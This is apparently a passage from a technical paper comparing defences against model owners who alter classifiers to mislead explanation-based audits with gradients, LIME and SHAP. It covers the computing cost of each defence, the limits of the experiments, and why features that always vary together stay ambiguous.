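The gradient defences need more access to the model than the defences for LIME and SHAP, but less knowledge of the data. Projection requires only the directions of variation around one input, while conditional Shapley values require a distribution for every set of known features. Even finding the directions for projection took two days of computing for CIFAR-10. For tables of personal data, checking queries or using recorded decisions is more practical, because these methods need only a sample of real cases.

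The experiments do not show whether the defences for gradients are safer than those for LIME and SHAP. The gradient defences were tested on altered image classifiers, while query checking and Rule of Thumb were tested on altered one-feature rules for tabular data. Only Anders and colleagues altered models specifically to defeat their own defence. An owner who chooses the auditor's sample can also influence every estimate in the table.

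Features that always vary together would remain ambiguous even with better estimates. Projected gradients, conditional Shapley values and Rule of Thumb give the income model and the tax model the same explanation, because the two models make the same decisions about all real applicants. To find out which feature the model uses, an auditor has to change one without the other, but that makes the query unrealistic, and the owner can prepare misleading answers to unrealistic queries. Inspecting the model's code and weights could settle the question, but only if the auditor can confirm that they belong to the model in use.
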